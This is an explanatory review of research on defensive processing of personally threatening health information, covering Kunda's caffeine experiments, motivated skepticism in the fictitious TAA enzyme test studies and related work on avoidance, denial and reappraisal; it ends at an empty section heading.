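# Defensive Processing of Personally Threatening Health Information

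## What is defensive processing of health information?

Defensive processing is handling information in a way that avoids or weakens a conclusion that threatens oneself. Suppose that a woman who drinks six cups of coffee a day starts reading an article about a study linking caffeine to a serious disease in women. She might stop after the second paragraph. She might finish it and decide that the sample was too small, or remember a grandmother who drank coffee until she was ninety. A friend who drinks only herbal tea, and so has nothing to lose if the result is true, reads the same article, sees nothing wrong with the sample and believes the result. The coffee drinker's objection may still be correct, since samples often are too small. Defensive processing refers to how a person reaches a judgment, not to whether the judgment is right.

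Psychologists and health communication researchers study defensive processing because the people most at risk are often the ones who dismiss a warning. Dillard, Meczkowski and Yang (2018), in *Defensive Reactions to Threatening Health Messages*, found that earlier work attributed these reactions to seeing no effective way to remove the danger or to already being committed to a habit the message warns against. Defensive processing is also relevant to proposals to have people without expert knowledge judge disputed claims after hearing AI systems argue, because a judge with something at stake may respond to an argument's conclusion as well as its strength.

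### How a wish shapes a judgment

Early social psychologists assumed that people can believe things because they want to. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that people in all the supporting experiments might have drawn flattering conclusions about themselves simply because those conclusions seemed more plausible, given what they already believed. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, answered the critics by reviewing the experiments and describing the steps by which a wish could influence a judgment.

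Her account begins with two kinds of motive. An accuracy motive is the wish to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is. A directional motive is the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Experimenters create an accuracy motive by giving participants a reason to avoid mistakes without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by telling them that they will have to justify their judgments to other people. These participants generally think harder and rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In Tetlock's experiments, the warning worked only if participants received it before they saw the evidence, which suggests that it changed how they took in the evidence. Thinking harder does not always improve judgment, however. Tetlock and Boettger found that irrelevant details swayed people's predictions about a person more when they expected to justify those predictions than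 when they did not.

A directional motive influences which beliefs and rules a person uses. For example, the coffee drinker's wish to be healthy might prompt a biased question, such as whether the study was badly done. She would then search her memory and mostly recall beliefs that support the answer she hopes for, for instance that small samples mislead or that newspapers exaggerate. She might combine these into a new belief, perhaps that caffeine harms only people who sleep badly. Once she had a justification that she thought would persuade a dispassionate observer, she would reject the article.

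Kunda took the phrase "illusion of objectivity" from Pyszczynski and Greenberg to describe the result. The coffee drinker has reasons and has tried to be rational, but she does not notice that she consulted only part of what she knows. If she had wanted the opposite conclusion, she would probably have remembered other facts and applied other rules, and she might have justified that conclusion just as comfortably.

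People can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led extraverts and introverts to think that one trait or the other was beneficial. Both groups then described themselves as having more of the favored trait, but the extraverts still described themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment research on whether it deters crime. After reading a single study, participants on both sides moved toward its conclusion. The two sides diverged once they had also received criticisms of the research and counterarguments. Kunda concluded that people accept unwelcome evidence only when they cannot refute it.

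The biased search of memory is the least secure part of the account because nobody can observe it directly, though some experiments come close to doing so. Participants who had learned that introversion was desirable recalled more introverted episodes from their own lives, and recalled them faster. Ross, McFarland and Fletcher persuaded some people that toothbrushing was bad for them, and these people then reported having brushed less often recently. But they may have inferred their past behavior from their new attitude, without a biased search. Kunda called the case "by no means ironclad". She also left open the possibility that a wish only prompts people to ask a one-sided question, which they then answer by their usual habit of looking for confirming instances.

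Later work gives some reason to think a wish does more than that. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (2019) describes a task in which participants gathered data until they were ready to decide whether they were in a desirable or an undesirable state. They needed less data to settle on the desirable answer, and a smaller share of it had to support that answer. According to the study's computational model, participants started out biased toward the desirable answer and also gave more weight to data that favored it. More evidence would correct a starting bias alone, but it is less likely to correct uneven weighting, which can make the error grow.

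### Belief, wish and stake

What the coffee drinker believes, what she wants and what she has at stake are easy to confuse. Her prior belief is what she thought about caffeine before she opened the article. Her wish is what she would like to be true. Her stake is what she stands to lose if the claim is correct, and it depends on the claim's personal relevance, the degree to which it applies to her. In heavy coffee drinkers these tend to align, but they don't always. The friend who drinks tea may have been just as sure that coffee was harmless. The coffee drinker may have suspected for years that it was bad for her and still hope that it is not. Her husband, who has been urging her to cut down, does not have his own health at stake and might be pleased with the article.

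Much of the older evidence could reflect either defensiveness or doubt based on prior beliefs. Kassarjian and Cohen reported in 1965 that the US Surgeon General's report on smoking persuaded smokers less than nonsmokers. The smokers may have been defensive, but as Kunda pointed out, they may also have thought smoking less dangerous before they heard of the report. Doubting a claim because it conflicts with what one has already learned may be reasonable.

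Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, separated what people wanted from what they believed by using the 2016 US presidential election, in which many people who wanted Donald Trump to win expected Hillary Clinton to. They recruited 900 Americans and analyzed the answers of 811. Each participant named the candidate they wanted to win and rated their confidence about who would win. They then read randomly assigned polling results that favored one candidate or the other, and rated their confidence again. Participants moved further toward the polls when the polls favored the candidate they wanted, whether or not they had expected that candidate to win. They also moved more toward polls that contradicted their expectations than toward polls that confirmed them, probably because many had started out close to certain and had little room to become more confident. When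 the researchers excluded the most confident participants, the effect of prior belief nearly vanished, but the effect of preference remained.

Experiments on how people estimate their own risks are closer to health than election forecasts are. Participants estimate their risk of an unpleasant event, learn how common it is, and estimate again. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014), participants revised their estimates of their own risk more after good news than after bad. For their estimates of how common the events were in the population, prior beliefs could explain the difference. This is roughly what one would expect if having a personal stake affects how people revise their estimates. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (2017) also found larger revisions after good news, even after accounting for prior beliefs, but Shah and colleagues had obtained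 partly different results. Part of the disagreement is about how an unbiased reasoner would have revised the estimates using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of evidence.

Because she has a stake in the answer, the coffee drinker has a reason to want good news (a directional motive) and a better reason than her friend to get the answer right (an accuracy motive). Kunda suspected that combining these motives could often make the bias worse, because someone for whom a mistake would have serious consequences may work harder to justify the conclusion they want. When Kunda wrote, nobody had seriously tried to test this.

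### Four defensive reactions

Finding fault with a study is one of several ways people deal with a threatening message. *Defensive reactions to health-promoting information*, a research review by van 't Riet and Ruiter (2013), distinguishes avoidance, denial, cognitive reappraisal and suppression.

Avoidance is keeping away from the information. In interviews for *Research on the Process and Influencing Factors of Online Diabetes Information Users’ Avoidance Behavior* (2023), people described swiping away posts about diabetes, leaving the app and, in one case, turning off the phone. Denial is rejecting the claim. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, measured it partly by asking participants whether they thought the information about disease risks was exaggerated. Cognitive reappraisal is accepting the claim but changing what it means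 for oneself. A participant in the same study could accept that unhealthy habits raise the risk of disease but add "I know people who had unhealthy habits and lived long lives", or trust that doctors would find a cure. Suppression is trying to keep the threat out of mind. After people watched a video about indoor tanning and melanoma, a skin cancer, Dillard and colleagues asked them about statements including "I tried to not think about the effects of tanning."

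Other researchers classify defensive reactions differently. Dillard and colleagues started with eight candidate reactions and tested which were distinct in people's answers, using the tanning study of 311 people and a survey of 849 Americans during the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Dallas. In the tanning study, denying one's own risk, arguing against the message and disparaging its source were almost impossible to tell apart, so the researchers merged them. They also tested whether one reaction makes the others unnecessary, as it might if any one were enough to calm a person down. Apparently it does not, since 35 percent of the Ebola sample and 28 percent of the tanning sample reported two or more reactions. The figure is probably higher among people who are actually threatened, because more than half of the tanning sample did not use tanning beds and had little to be defensive about.

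Questionnaires are poorly suited to measuring avoidance, and Moussaoui and colleagues left it out of their online survey. In *Patterns of defensive responding to health risk information*, Epton and Harris (2016) instead observed what people chose to read. Participants in two studies (692 and 705 people) decided whether to read anything, which health behavior to read about, and whether they wanted general information, information about themselves or counterarguments. Those who picked a risk that did not apply to them were also more likely to avoid threatening details and to choose the counterarguments.

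A defensive reader may still change her habits. Van 't Riet and Ruiter argue that defensive reactions can occur alongside adaptive ones and may even promote them. Moussaoui and colleagues cite a four-country study of cigarette warning labels by Cho and colleagues, in which smokers who showed stronger reactance (resistance to a message that feels controlling) were slightly more likely to try to quit. This correlation does not show that reactance led them to try, because the smokers who were annoyed by the labels may have been the ones who took them seriously.

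van 't Riet and Ruiter also suggest, as a preliminary answer, that reappraisal is the reaction most likely to get in the way of healthier behavior, and that it has the greatest potential to relieve distress. The survey by Moussaoui and colleagues gives this no support. Among 230 people in Mexico and Chile who had at least one unhealthy habit, suppression was the only reaction that went with a weaker intention to change. But they measured intention just after an online health course, and people who intend to change often do not.

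### How researchers test for it

To test whether a threat affects judgment, researchers usually hold the quality of the evidence constant and vary whether it threatens the reader. Kunda described two ways to do this. Researchers can give one message to people with opposite directional motives, or give people with the same motive messages that reach opposite conclusions. In a 1989 experiment, she and Sherman did both. Heavy and light caffeine consumers read a detailed description of a study in which caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Heavy consumers had a reason to doubt the first version, and light consumers had a reason to doubt the second. If each group was more critical of the version it had reason to doubt, a general distrust of research among heavy consumers could not fully explain the results.

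Results can mislead when a study doesn't compare people who dislike a conclusion with people who welcome it. Petty and Cacioppo gave students arguments for policies that the students disliked, such as higher tuition. Students who expected the policy to affect them were more persuaded by strong arguments, and less persuaded by weak ones, than students who did not. The affected students seemed to be reading carefully and impartially. But Kunda objected that people who wanted the policy might have found the strong arguments even stronger, and most studies of this type included no such people.

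Grouping people by habit also has a weakness. Coffee drinkers, for example, may drink coffee partly because they already think it is harmless. The best remedy is to randomly assign who faces the threat. Where researchers cannot do that, a well-chosen comparison group helps. In Kunda's 1987 caffeine experiments, that group was men, who read about a danger to women.

Researchers also need separate measures of belief, scrutiny, intention and behavior. The coffee drinker could find fault with the study, conclude that it is probably right anyway, resolve to cut down, and then drink coffee the next morning as usual. Researchers who measured only belief would miss most of this. They would also miss motivated skepticism, which is demanding more or better evidence for an unwelcome conclusion than for a welcome one. To detect it, Sherman and Kunda asked readers to list the strengths of the study's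 methods and rate details such as sample size.

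## Do people at risk discount evidence that a habit harms them?

In experiments Kunda published in 1987, men and women read an article that described caffeine as a danger to women. *Self-Affirmation and the Processing of Health-Risk Information* (Napper, 2005) reports that the article linked caffeine to breast cancer and to fibrocystic disease, which causes noncancerous lumps in the breast. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, caffeine consumption made no difference.

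Kunda included men to separate what readers wanted from what they already believed. Heavy coffee drinkers may already think that coffee is safe, which would give them a reason to doubt the article. Men who drink a lot of coffee presumably think so too, so if that belief explained the women's doubts, the men who consumed the most caffeine should also have been the most doubtful men, but they were not.

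The argument works only if men and women with the same habit have the same beliefs about it, and they may not. Unlike a man, a woman who has drunk coffee every morning for fifteen years and never found a lump has a little evidence against the article. The men may also have read less carefully because the disease did not threaten them.

Kunda then made the disease sound less serious by having the article describe it as a common condition that some doctors did not consider a disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine no longer differed from those who consumed little in how convincing they found the article. This result is hard to explain by prior belief alone, because a woman who is sure that caffeine is unrelated to breast lumps should doubt the article whether the lumps are dangerous or trivial.

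This difference can still be explained without wishful thinking. A heavy coffee drinker who feels well can be fairly confident that coffee has not given her a serious disease, but she could easily have a trivial one without knowing. Her experience is therefore stronger evidence against the alarming article than against the mild one. Napper also describes the serious and mild versions as belonging to separate experiments. Finding a difference in one experiment and none in another is weaker evidence than randomly assigning readers to one version or the other within a single experiment.

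The heavy consumers did not dismiss the alarming article altogether, though their doubts seem to have weakened its effect. Block and Williams (2002) point out in *Undoing the Effects of Seizing and Freezing* that these women thought themselves more likely to develop fibrocystic disease than the light consumers did. This is consistent with doubting the article, since a woman who drinks a lot of coffee should expect a somewhat higher risk even if she gives the article only a one-in-three chance of being right.

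### A stricter standard of proof

One possible explanation is that the heavy consumers demanded more evidence before accepting the article's conclusion. Thagard and Kunda (1987), in *Hot Cognition*, designed a computer model to show how this could happen. In their example, a woman named Sandra drinks coffee and wants to be healthy. When the program evaluates a general rule, such as that women who drink coffee get fibrocystic disease, it first determines what the rule would mean for Sandra's goals.

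If the rule has no bearing on Sandra, the program applies its ordinary standard, which depends on how many examples support the rule and how much such cases usually vary. A few samples of a new metal burning with a green flame suggest that all of it does, but a few blue birds of a new species are weaker evidence that the whole species is blue, because birds vary more in color than metals do in how they burn. If the rule is bad news for Sandra, the program searches its memory for counterexamples and requires more supporting examples. If the rule is good news, it searches for supporting examples and requires fewer. The program still accepts an unwelcome conclusion if the evidence is strong enough.

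This fits the caffeine results fairly well, because the rule matters only to a woman who drinks coffee and cares about her health. The program would have no reason to raise its standard for a man or for a woman who avoids coffee. Thagard and Kunda also took the 1987 results to suggest that a person must want a conclusion strongly before the wish affects reasoning, which would explain the results for the mild version of the disease. But reproducing a pattern with a program shows only that the explanation is possible, and Thagard and Kunda acknowledged that they had no direct evidence that the women had applied a stricter standard.

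### How coffee drinkers read the message

The women in Kunda's experiments might have reached their doubts by skimming the article to avoid upsetting themselves, or by reading it closely and arguing with it. Liberman and Chaiken tried to find out which in an experiment published in 1992.

Liberman and Chaiken also used a message about a link between caffeine and fibrocystic disease, but theirs contained evidence on both sides. Most of the evidence supported the link in the high-threat version and went against it in the low-threat version. They compared coffee drinkers, for whom the threat was relevant, with readers for whom it was not, and matched the two groups on how strongly they had believed in the link beforehand.

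After reading, the coffee drinkers believed in the link less than the others did, whichever version they had read. They reported putting more effort into reading the message than the others did, which suggests that they had not avoided it. This is not conclusive, because people may exaggerate how carefully they read about something that concerns them, but an experiment on intelligence tests suggests something similar. Wyer and Frey told participants that they had done well or badly on an intelligence test, then gave them arguments for and against such tests. Those told they had done badly thought the tests less valid, yet they remembered more of the arguments in the tests' favor. Kunda took this as indirect evidence that they had been trying to refute those arguments.

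The coffee drinkers saw more weaknesses in the evidence for the link than in the evidence against it. The other readers found about as many weaknesses on each side and, unlike the coffee drinkers, judged the evidence for the link to be better overall. Liberman and Chaiken called the coffee drinkers' approach "defensive systematic processing", meaning careful reading that is more critical of threatening passages than of reassuring ones.

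The coffee drinkers' one-sided criticism is more informative than the difference in belief. If they distrusted health research in general, they would have criticized the reassuring studies too.

It is less clear which group judged the evidence correctly. The result shows that coffee drinkers and other readers disagreed, but the other readers may not have been neutral, even though they had nothing at stake. Someone who avoids coffee might be pleased to hear that it is harmful, or might avoid it because she worries about her health and takes most warnings seriously. Having experts in medical research rate the same passages would have helped to show whether the coffee drinkers were too critical or the others not critical enough.

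### What matching cannot fix

Liberman and Chaiken matched participants on prior belief, which addressed the objection that coffee drinkers had started out more skeptical about the link. The two groups may still have differed in ways other than what they stood to lose.

Two people can give the same answer with different degrees of confidence. A woman who has never thought about caffeine and one who has read a dozen conflicting articles might both say that a link to breast disease is about as likely as not. A new article should move the first woman further, because she has less evidence to weigh against it. If the women who drink coffee have thought more about the subject, they could change their minds less for this reason alone.

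Matching can also create a difference that looks like defensiveness. Suppose coffee drinkers rate the link at 4 out of 10 on average and other women rate it at 6, and a researcher selects women from both groups who answered 5. Answers vary partly by chance, so the same woman might have said 4 or 6 on another day. The best estimate of her usual belief is therefore her group's average plus a fraction of the distance from that average to her answer. The fraction is the question's reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects lasting differences between people. With a reliability of 0.7, the estimate is 4 + 0.7 × (5 − 4) = 4.7 for the selected coffee drinkers and 6 + 0.7 × (5 − 6) = 5.3 for the others. If the researcher gave everyone an irrelevant article and asked again, the coffee drinkers would probably score 0.6 points lower than the others.

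These numbers are invented. How much the problem affected Liberman and Chaiken's result depends on how far apart the groups were before matching and how reliable the question was. The problem would not readily explain the one-sided criticism unless the coffee drinkers' lower usual belief in the link also led them to see more faults in the evidence for it. That is possible, since people who think a claim is false often look harder for mistakes in the studies that support it.

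The difficulty remains that people's beliefs help determine whether they drink coffee, and drinking it gives them further experience to draw on. Kunda raised the same objection to other experiments in her 1987 paper. In those experiments, people considered their own characteristics especially helpful for a happy marriage or for success in their studies. For academic success, people who did not care about the outcome showed no such tendency. Even so, Kunda wrote that people with different characteristics may have held different beliefs to begin with.

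Sherman and Kunda reversed the message in 1989, which helps somewhat to separate defensiveness from prior beliefs. Napper reports that light consumers were the least persuaded when the message described caffeine as protective. But this does not rule out prior beliefs as an explanation, since some people drink little coffee because they think it is bad for them, and they would have been surprised to learn that it protects against disease.

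Outside health, researchers can more easily assign people at random to have a stake in a conclusion. Klein and Kunda told participants that they would play a history trivia game and showed them a man who got every question right in a sample round. Some participants expected him to be their partner and others their opponent. The future partners thought he was better at history than the future opponents did. The opponents also gave luck a larger role in the game and thought the average student was better at it, both of which made his perfect score less impressive. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should not have differed in their prior beliefs. Their wishes apparently affected their judgment, but only within limits, since even the opponents rated him above average.

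This makes it more plausible that a wish also affected the coffee drinkers. It cannot show how much of their skepticism came from the wish, because a trivia game has much lower stakes than a disease and doesn't involve a habit that the players have had years to form beliefs about.

### Later studies of coffee and alcohol

Kunda's caffeine experiments appear to have no published direct replication. The nearest attempt is Jackson's (2006) master's thesis, *Health Locus of Control and Defensive Bias*. College-aged participants reported how much caffeine they consumed, read an article online linking caffeine to fibrocystic disease, and answered questions about caffeine and health. The participants whom the article threatened most were no more defensive than those it threatened least. Jackson also asked whether participants thought they controlled their own health, but found no relationship between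 this belief and defensiveness.

The article described the same danger to the same kind of people as in the earlier experiments, but the effect did not appear. Jackson wanted to see how people respond to a threat from an unfamiliar disorder, and such a disorder may not frighten readers, much as the mild version of the disease did not seem to trouble Kunda's participants. This could reconcile the results, though it is too convenient an explanation to rely on. A single thesis cannot overturn the earlier experiments, but it is a reason to suspect that the effect is small or depends on details that nobody has identified.

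Other researchers have continued to compare coffee drinkers with people who do not drink coffee, mostly while testing ways to reduce defensiveness. Some of these experiments are small. *How self-affirmation reduces defensive processing of threatening health information* (2009) had 84 participants, split into four groups by whether they drank coffee and whether they had first done a self-affirmation exercise. With about twenty people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only large differences.

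Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) concluded from the early work that health messages are often least persuasive to the people for whom they are most relevant. Two of the four studies they cited, Kunda's and Liberman and Chaiken's, concern the same drink and the same disease, so the claim needs support from studies of other habits. Alcohol is a good candidate because it raises the risk of breast cancer and many drinkers do not know this.

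Napper quotes several female students who had learned that their heavy drinking could put them at risk of breast cancer. One suspected the researchers of having "changed or used figures that suited them". Another admitted to drinking too much but added that other students did too, and that she was sure to drink less after university. A third wrote, "I'm sceptical, but maybe it's because I don't want to believe it." Kunda's account implies that people do not notice the influence of their wishes, but this student at least suspected it. Still, students who drank little might have raised some of the same objections to the figures, so the quotations illustrate defensiveness but do not show that the risk caused it.

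A much larger experiment from 2025, *This needs to be told to everyone*, collected written reactions to warnings about alcohol and breast cancer from 748 American women aged 21 to 29. The researchers judged that a fifth of the responses showed the information was new to the participant. Future studies could therefore improve on the caffeine experiments by comparing heavy and light drinkers who had never heard of the link. Neither group would have a settled opinion about it, although they could still differ in how harmful they thought alcohol was in general. The published analysis had a different purpose, and found that the types of response did not vary with the women's demographics or with the warning's pictures and wording.

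Researchers can also randomly assign people to see different warnings and test whether the effect differs between drinkers and nondrinkers. *Message reactance as a mediator of effects of alcohol and cancer risk* (2026) compared definite statements, such as "drinking alcohol causes cancer", with statements that it may cause cancer. The researchers expected definite wording to make people more certain of the link, but also to provoke resistance that would cancel part of the gain. They thought this resistance might be strongest in heavy drinkers. Random assignment allows differences in response between the two groups to be attributed to the wording. But drinking was not randomly assigned, so if definite wording backfired only among heavy drinkers, the reason could be the threat to them or something else they have in common.

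### The size of the effect

There is no reliable estimate of how much people at risk discount evidence that a habit harms them. The accounts of the caffeine experiments by Kunda and Napper give the direction of the differences but not their size, and Jackson's result suggests that the difference may sometimes be close to zero. Where the effect did appear, it appeared only when the disease was serious, and heavy consumers still recognized that their own risk was higher.

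The evidence is far more about belief than about intention or behavior. Heavy caffeine consumers found a warning less convincing, and coffee drinkers believed less in a link to harm and criticized the evidence for it more. In the survey by Moussaoui and colleagues, however, people who denied a risk did not report weaker intentions to change.

Comparing people with and without a habit is a poor way to study intention and behavior. A woman who drinks one cup of coffee a week has almost nothing to give up, so her plans cannot be used to judge those of a woman who drinks six cups a day. To learn whether a warning changes what heavy coffee drinkers do, researchers have to compare heavy drinkers who read it with heavy drinkers who read something else. The warning could change their behavior even if they believed it less than other readers did.

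## How do people treat an unwelcome test result?

In the 1980s the psychologists John Jemmott, Peter Ditto and Robert Croyle began giving students test results for a condition that does not exist. They randomly chose which students were told they had it, something researchers cannot do with a habit such as heavy coffee drinking. Because the students had never heard of the condition, they had no settled opinions about it or habits to defend.

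### The invented enzyme deficiency

A student takes part in what she believes is a study of health. The experimenter tells her that some people lack an enzyme called thioamine acetylase (TAA). After learning what a change of color would mean, she puts saliva on a strip of paper and waits. She then fills in a questionnaire about, among other things, how serious a threat the deficiency is and how accurate she thinks the test was. In the debriefing, the experimenter explains that the deficiency is fictitious and that the strip could not have revealed anything about her health.

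The student is told that she has a deficiency, but never that she is ill. In the version that *Coping With Health Threat* describes, participants believed that the deficiency was a risk factor for disorders of the pancreas. In *Psychological Reactions to Risk Factor Testing*, Croyle and Jemmott (1991) define a risk factor as anything associated with a higher probability of disease, such as high cholesterol. Someone with a risk factor may feel well, so the test is often the only sign that anything is wrong, and rejecting the test removes the whole threat.

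Giving healthy people a false diagnosis is ethically uncomfortable. Participants cannot agree to the deception beforehand, because it works only if they don't know about it. Medical labels can also do harm themselves. Croyle and Jemmott cite a 1978 study by Haynes and colleagues, who found that workers missed more days after learning that they had high blood pressure. They also cite Bergman and Stamm's 1967 study of "cardiac nondisease", in which schoolchildren with healthy hearts led restricted lives because of a supposed heart condition.

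A false diagnosis in a laboratory lasts for minutes instead of years, but a debriefing may not completely undo its effects. In 1975, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard found this with false feedback about a skill rather than a disease. They gave participants made-up scores for telling real suicide notes from fake ones. Even after learning that the scores were made up, participants still tended to rate their ability in line with them. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how false impressions outlast their evidence, worked much better. Researchers who use the TAA procedure therefore have reason to do more than tell participants that the test was fake.

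The deception also creates a scientific problem. A student has more reason to suspect a trick when a psychologist tells her she has a deficiency she has never heard of than when she is told she is healthy. If bad news makes people more suspicious of the experiment, some of them will give the test a low rating for accuracy because they have recognized the deception.

### Playing down the result

Jemmott, Ditto and Croyle reported the basic finding in 1986. According to Renner's summary in *Biased Reasoning*, participants who believed they had a deficiency thought the test was less accurate and the deficiency a less serious threat to health than participants who believed they did not have it.

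Both judgments make the news easier to bear, but a reason to distrust the test is not a reason to think the condition is mild. If the strip was faulty, the student has learned nothing about how dangerous it is to lack the enzyme, so even sensible doubts about the test cannot explain the difference in rated seriousness. Her own good health might explain part of it. If she believes the result and feels fine, she has some evidence that people can feel fine without the enzyme, though this evidence is weak if the harm is supposed to come later.

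The 1986 experiment also varied how common participants believed the deficiency to be, and they considered it more serious when they thought it was rare. In a 1989 paper, *From Rarity to Evaluative Extremity*, Ditto and Jemmott extended the idea to desirable characteristics, which seem better when few people have them. There is some basis for judging a condition's seriousness by its rarity, since a condition shared by most healthy adults is unlikely to be crippling. But this rule can mislead people badly about conditions such as high blood pressure, which is both common and dangerous.

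People who get bad news can reassure themselves by deciding that many others have the same condition. Jemmott, Croyle and Ditto found in 1988 that people who had had a medical condition estimated it to be more common than other people did, and that physicians did the same for conditions they had had themselves. This pattern could come from a wish for company in misfortune, or from ordinary experience, because people with asthma, for example, probably notice and meet more people with asthma.

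*Coping With Health Threat* shows that another person can influence these judgments. Every participant in the experiment tested positive alongside a second student, who was secretly working with the researchers and received either a positive or a negative result. In half the sessions, the second student remarked that the deficiency was nothing much to worry about. The remark made participants less concerned, but what they intended to do about the deficiency depended instead on whether the other student had also tested positive, apparently because that result changed how common they thought the deficiency was.

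In a 1988 study, Ditto, Jemmott and Darley told some participants that the deficiency was treatable and told others nothing about treatment. If people simply rate how bad a condition is, a treatable one should seem less serious to everybody. Defensiveness further predicts that people who have just tested positive should accept the result more easily when they know of a treatment, because the result is then less threatening. Participants with the supposed deficiency were indeed less inclined to play down the result when they knew that they could be treated.

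People can play down a result and still take it seriously in other ways. Croyle and Sande reported in 1988 that students who tested positive doubted the test, as in the other experiments, but also reported more symptoms and past behavior that fitted the diagnosis. A person might naturally think "that test can't be right" and then remember that she has been getting a lot of headaches. But these students do not fit well with Kunda's account, in which a memory search turns up mostly comforting facts. Either the diagnosis prompted them to look for signs of illness, or they were checking whether it could be true.

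### Waiting for the strip to change color

Ratings show what people conclude but little about how they reach that conclusion, so Ditto and Lopez (1992), in *Motivated Skepticism*, watched what participants did while taking the test. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert described the experiment in a newspaper article, which Decision Science News quotes in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

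Participants put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. The researchers told some of them that green meant they had the enzyme deficiency, and told others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color, so the result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

The participants who were hoping for green waited much longer to accept that the test was over and were more likely to test themselves again. In this experiment and a second one with the same invented deficiency, people with the unfavorable result named more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the test, and rated it less accurate.

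The number of recent irregularities students reported on the questionnaire, such as sleeping badly or skipping breakfast, is the most revealing of these measures. If a missed breakfast can spoil a saliva test, it can do so whether the result is good or bad. Since students were randomly assigned their results, the two groups must have had about as many irregularities to report, but those who got good news reported fewer.

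The waiting times are harder to interpret because no change after twenty seconds could mean the result is final or the reaction is slow. The group that hoped for green had a reason to keep waiting, since they could still get good news while the other group could only lose it. Retesting has a rational explanation too. Still, participants in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* also stopped sooner when they reached the answer they wanted.

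Ditto and Lopez found the same pattern outside medicine. In another of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence from unflattering information that they uncovered one card at a time. According to Gilbert, participants who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something good, while those who disliked him stopped after a few. The participants' own health was not at stake, so the extra searching cannot be limited to medical threats. It seems to come from disliking the conclusion the evidence supports.

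### More thinking or different thinking?

Ditto and Lopez explained all this by how much people think about a conclusion. In their quantity-of-processing view, people analyze bad news carefully but give good news only a quick look. Careful analysis is more likely to reveal a test's weaknesses, so people are more likely to doubt a bad result than a good one. On this view, the difference in belief results from the difference in effort, and people need no special method for rejecting things they dislike.

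The usual alternative is that people look for support when the news is good and for objections when it is bad. Both views predict that people will rate a test as less accurate after bad news, so Jemmott and his colleagues' result fits either one. The views make different predictions if researchers also vary how good the test is, as the following made-up accuracy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, illustrate.

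| Result and quality of the test | If people mark down all bad news | If people examine bad news more closely |
|---|---|---|
| Good news, reliable test | 6 | 6 |
| Good news, unreliable test | 5 | 6 |
| Bad news, reliable test | 4 | 6 |
| Bad news, unreliable test | 3 | 3 |

The average is lower for bad news in both columns. In the left column, people notice when a test is unreliable whether the news is good or bad, and they take off two more points for bad news. In the right column, only people who get bad news notice the quality of the test, and they accept the result when the test is reliable.

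In 1998, Ditto and colleagues gave participants TAA test results along with false information about how reliable the test was. Renner reports that this information strongly affected the ratings of participants who received bad news, but not of those who received good news. When told the test was highly reliable, participants with bad news accepted their result about as readily as the others accepted good news.

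The people with bad news seem more reasonable here than in the earlier experiments, because they adjusted their judgment to the quality of the evidence and those with good news did not. If anyone made a mistake, it was arguably the participants who trusted a poor test because the result was good news. Outside the laboratory, this mistake could keep someone who is ill from going back to the doctor.

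Close examination takes effort, so people who are busy with something else should do less of it. The 1998 paper also tested this, using personal evaluations instead of a medical test. Participants received a favorable or unfavorable evaluation from someone who had either chosen freely what to write or had no choice. An evaluation that someone had to write is weak evidence of what the writer thinks. Participants normally took this into account when the evaluation was unfavorable, but much less when it was favorable. This difference shrank when they had to do a second mental task at the same time.

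A second task helped unwelcome news get through, which suggests that people reject such news through effort rather than by reflex. A distracted person may also be easier to convince of something unpleasant with flawed evidence, because she has no attention left to notice the flaws. A second task may not have the same effect on people who have just received a medical diagnosis, since fear may hold their attention better than a stranger's opinion does.

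Experiments with consumers have had similar results. In *Motivated Reasoning* (2000), researchers created a preference for a brand and then showed participants a message that supported or contradicted it, with strong or weak arguments. Participants processed the message more systematically when it contradicted their preference. Long experience with a favorite brand cannot explain the difference, because the researchers had created the preference.

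People may examine a conclusion closely because it contradicts what they already believe, as well as because they dislike it. Renner notes that when Edwards and Smith (1996) studied arguments that conflict with people's beliefs, people spent longer reading them, thought about them more and judged them weaker. If a student assumes that she is healthy, bad news both contradicts her belief and disappoints her, and either could make her examine the test more closely. The quantity-of-processing view describes what happens once she starts examining it, and it applies equally well to both causes.

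Closer examination can even improve reasoning. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) showed this with a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. People are given a rule and four cards, and must decide which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is false. For example, the rule might be that everyone with a certain trait dies young. Each card then represents one person, with "trait" or "no trait" on one side and "early death" or "late death" on the other. Each of these four labels is face up on one card.

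Most people want to turn over "trait" and "early death". They are right to choose "trait", because a late death on the back would break the rule that people with the trait die young. Turning over "early death" is useless, because the rule allows people without the trait to die young too. People tend to overlook the "late death" card, which would break the rule if the back said "trait". They usually look for cases that fit the rule, but solving the puzzle requires looking for cases that could prove it wrong.

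In the first of the two experiments, some participants had reason to think that such a rule applied to them, so if it was true, they could expect to die early. They solved the puzzle far more often than participants for whom the rule was harmless. In the second experiment, people who found a rule threatening because it supported an unflattering stereotype also did much better than others. The participants evidently could reason correctly all along, but most of them had no reason to try to prove a harmless rule false.

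The result fits the quantity-of-processing view, but it fits the alternative at least as well. Gilovich had earlier proposed that people ask whether they can believe a welcome claim and whether they must believe an unwelcome one. Asking the second question leads people directly to the card that could refute the rule. Someone who thought for twice as long but kept asking whether the rule could be true might turn over the wrong card with more confidence. The Wason task also rewards doubt. Looking hard for a counterexample helps a person test a rule, but it doesn't help her decide when to stop looking and go to the doctor.

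The two views may be fairly close. A person who wants to escape a conclusion thinks about it for longer, and probably spends much of that extra time finding objections, like the missed breakfasts that came to mind after a bad result. The 1998 experiment adds a limit to this resistance. If the objections turn out to be poor because the test is good, people mostly accept the conclusion. Thagard and Kunda built the same limit into their model of Sandra, the coffee drinker.

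### Real tests and later memories

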